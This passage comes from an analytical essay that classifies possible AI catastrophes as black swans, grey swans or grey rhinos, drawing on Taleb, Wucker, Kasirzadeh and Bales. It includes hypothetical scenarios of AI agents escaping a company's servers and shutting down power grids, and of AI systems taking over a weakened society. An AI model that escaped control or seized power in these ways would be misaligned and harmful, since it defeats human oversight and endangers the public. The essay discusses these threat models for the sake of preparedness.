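Mao Zedong's campaign to kill China's sparrows, which Taleb described in a podcast interview with Walker, is one example of how such failures happen. With fewer sparrows to eat them, insects multiplied and damaged the crops. Taleb blames the campaign for the great famine that followed, but most historians treat it as one cause among several and put more weight on the government's farm and grain policies. Still, the planners had intervened in a system they didn't understand, on a scale that made the mistake hard to reverse.

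An AI that performs well on every test anyone thought to run could still fail in a way that nobody has described. That particular failure would be a black swan. But people know from long experience that new technologies fail in unexpected ways, so AI failures of this kind are, as a class, a grey swan, and governments can prepare for them in general terms. Taleb told Ferriss that officials in Singapore started from what could go wrong and worked backwards to a defence against it. A hospital could do the same by making sure it can treat patients for a week without a network connection, whatever the cause of the outage.

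After such a failure, somebody would almost certainly claim to have found a prediction of it. Researchers, novelists and bloggers have published so many AI scenarios that anyone searching them could find a passage resembling nearly anything. A passage should count as a warning only if it described the mechanism closely enough for somebody to have acted on it.

### Developers, regulators and the public

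The table's labels are for a well-informed observer, but some people know much more about AI than others. Suppose that in 2027 AI agents escape from a company's servers and shut down several power grids.

The developer knows the most because it has its own test results, its staff's private worries and evidence withheld from outsiders, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report. If the company had rated an escape probable in an internal document and released the model anyway, the crisis would be a grey rhino for the company, even if every outsider considered it a remote possibility. If the staff had thought an escape possible but unlikely, the crisis would be a grey swan.

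A regulator knows what companies disclose and what its own testers find, so for most regulators the blackout would be a grey swan. But regulators, unlike ordinary people, have a duty to investigate. Ignorance would be a poor excuse for a regulator that had the authority to demand the full test results and never asked for them. It would be a better excuse if the regulator lacked that authority, and the legislators who withheld it would then have more to explain.

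For a patient whose hospital loses power, the blackout might well be a black swan. It could be one even for somebody who tried to stay informed. A viewer who watched Hattiangadi's video and trusted her expertise would have heard that there was no reason to worry about AI becoming smarter than people, and would have had good reason to be surprised. Another viewer who had read ABC News in September 2026 would have known that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of serious risks. For that person the crisis would be a grey swan, though neither viewer could have done much to prevent it.

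When someone says after an AI crisis that "nobody could have known", the useful reply is to ask who that includes. The public's surprise doesn't excuse the developer, and the regulator may have had no warning even if someone inside the company wrote a worried memo.

### How a sudden crisis can end a slow build-up

A sudden crisis can have causes that people watched develop for years. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In the "decisive" account, a single overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In her "accumulative" account, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

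She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made disinformation has destroyed most people's trust in the news. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals have taken over household devices to build botnets. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. Governments can't restore order because few people believe what they say, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

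In this scenario the cyberattack alone doesn't cause the catastrophe. A simple calculation shows how much the earlier damage could matter. Suppose that society can absorb any shock smaller than some size K, and that shocks follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5. If gradual damage cuts K in half, the chance that a shock exceeds it rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A 2% annual chance of collapse becomes 5.7%. If K falls to a quarter of its original size, the chance rises eightfold, to 16%. The shocks themselves have become no larger and no more frequent. (Nobody has measured the tail index for AI shocks, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

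Bales explains in more detail how AI could reduce K. He calls his account a "polycrisis" model, using a term for several crises that make one another worse. It makes three claims: AI will cause various harms, the harms will interact so that together they do more damage than they would separately, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. The interaction happens mainly because some harms make society worse at dealing with the rest:

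- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in Britain's hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

Bales thinks this makes an AI takeover more plausible than it would be in a healthy society. Critics of takeover scenarios often doubt that an AI system could seize power or would want it enough to take the risk. But if companies and governments had already handed most decisions to AI, a group of systems would need much less ability to take the rest. A society with failing institutions would also be slower to notice and respond. The loss of control might then look sudden, even though people had been giving it up for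 years.

Neither paper estimates how likely these scenarios are. Bales compares his approach to NASA's, which studies how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will. He deliberately leaves out the ways AI could help, such as by improving defences against cyberattacks. He also accepts that one harm can prevent worse ones, as might happen if a dramatic accident led to regulation. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can travel fast, but the world recovered, so it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

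In these accounts, the build-up and the trigger can belong to different categories. Lost jobs, surveillance and disinformation would be visible for years, so a government that saw them getting worse and did nothing would be neglecting a grey rhino. The attack on the power grids would be a grey swan. So would the collapse, because Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical threshold, and without one nobody could say how close society was to collapse. An inquiry that asked only whether officials could have predicted the cyberattack would miss the more important question of why a blackout brought down so much else. Wucker exaggerates when she says that a crash of grey rhinos lies behind nearly every black swan, but her remark would describe this kind of disaster fairly well.

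### What Taleb, Wucker and others have said about AI

The people who made these terms famous have said much more about AI's effects on markets and jobs than about catastrophe. When Carnegie Council (2016) interviewed Wucker, her five main grey rhinos were the fragmentation of the European Union, liquidity shortages in financial markets, political instability in the United States, climate change and the Middle East. AI wasn't among them, or among the three she named in 2019. When she called AI an "unidentified rhino" in 2017, she was talking about job markets. None of this shows that she would reject the label for an AI catastrophe, but it would be inaccurate to cite her as having applied it to one.

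Other writers have mostly followed her. Monahan (2024), in *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, considered whether AI is a grey rhino or a black swan for the future of work and concluded that workers face "a herd of Gray Rhinos". The term is reasonable here, since employers had been discussing automation for years, but this conclusion has no bearing on whether people will lose control of AI.

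Taleb's warnings about markets are easy to mistake for warnings about AI itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026) classifies his February warning as an "AI hazard", although the harm he warned of was bankrupt software companies and falling share prices.

Taleb was sceptical when Walker asked him about AI disasters. At the time of the interview, Walker remarked, language models had not produced any original scientific insights. Taleb said he didn't immediately see why anybody should stop AI, because a robot couldn't climb stairs and people could always shut down their computers. Walker replied that most people who worry about AI don't think it would need robots, and that the important step would be for AI to automate AI research. "Okay, then let's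 see if it can do that," Taleb answered. If it could, he would start to worry and accept constraints, but he said, "You can't put constraints ahead of time on research."

This fits part of Taleb's position in *The Precautionary Principle*. He told Walker that he opposes planting genetically modified crops in nature but not researching them. An AI failure that can be contained by switching off a computer resembles an accident at one of the small nuclear reactors he accepts.

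Taleb's position is harder to reconcile with his advice on pandemics. He told Ferriss, "If you must panic, panic early", and Scott Patterson, a journalist who joined the interview, criticised health authorities for deciding to "sit tight and assess" in early 2020. Waiting to see whether AI can automate its own development looks much like sitting tight. Taleb could answer that the virus was already spreading in January 2020, whereas he saw no comparable mechanism for AI. That answer is weaker since the attack on Hugging Face, because switching off one computer doesn't stop software that has reached others. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the condition he gave Walker has also been partly met, so by his own rule it is at least time to discuss constraints.
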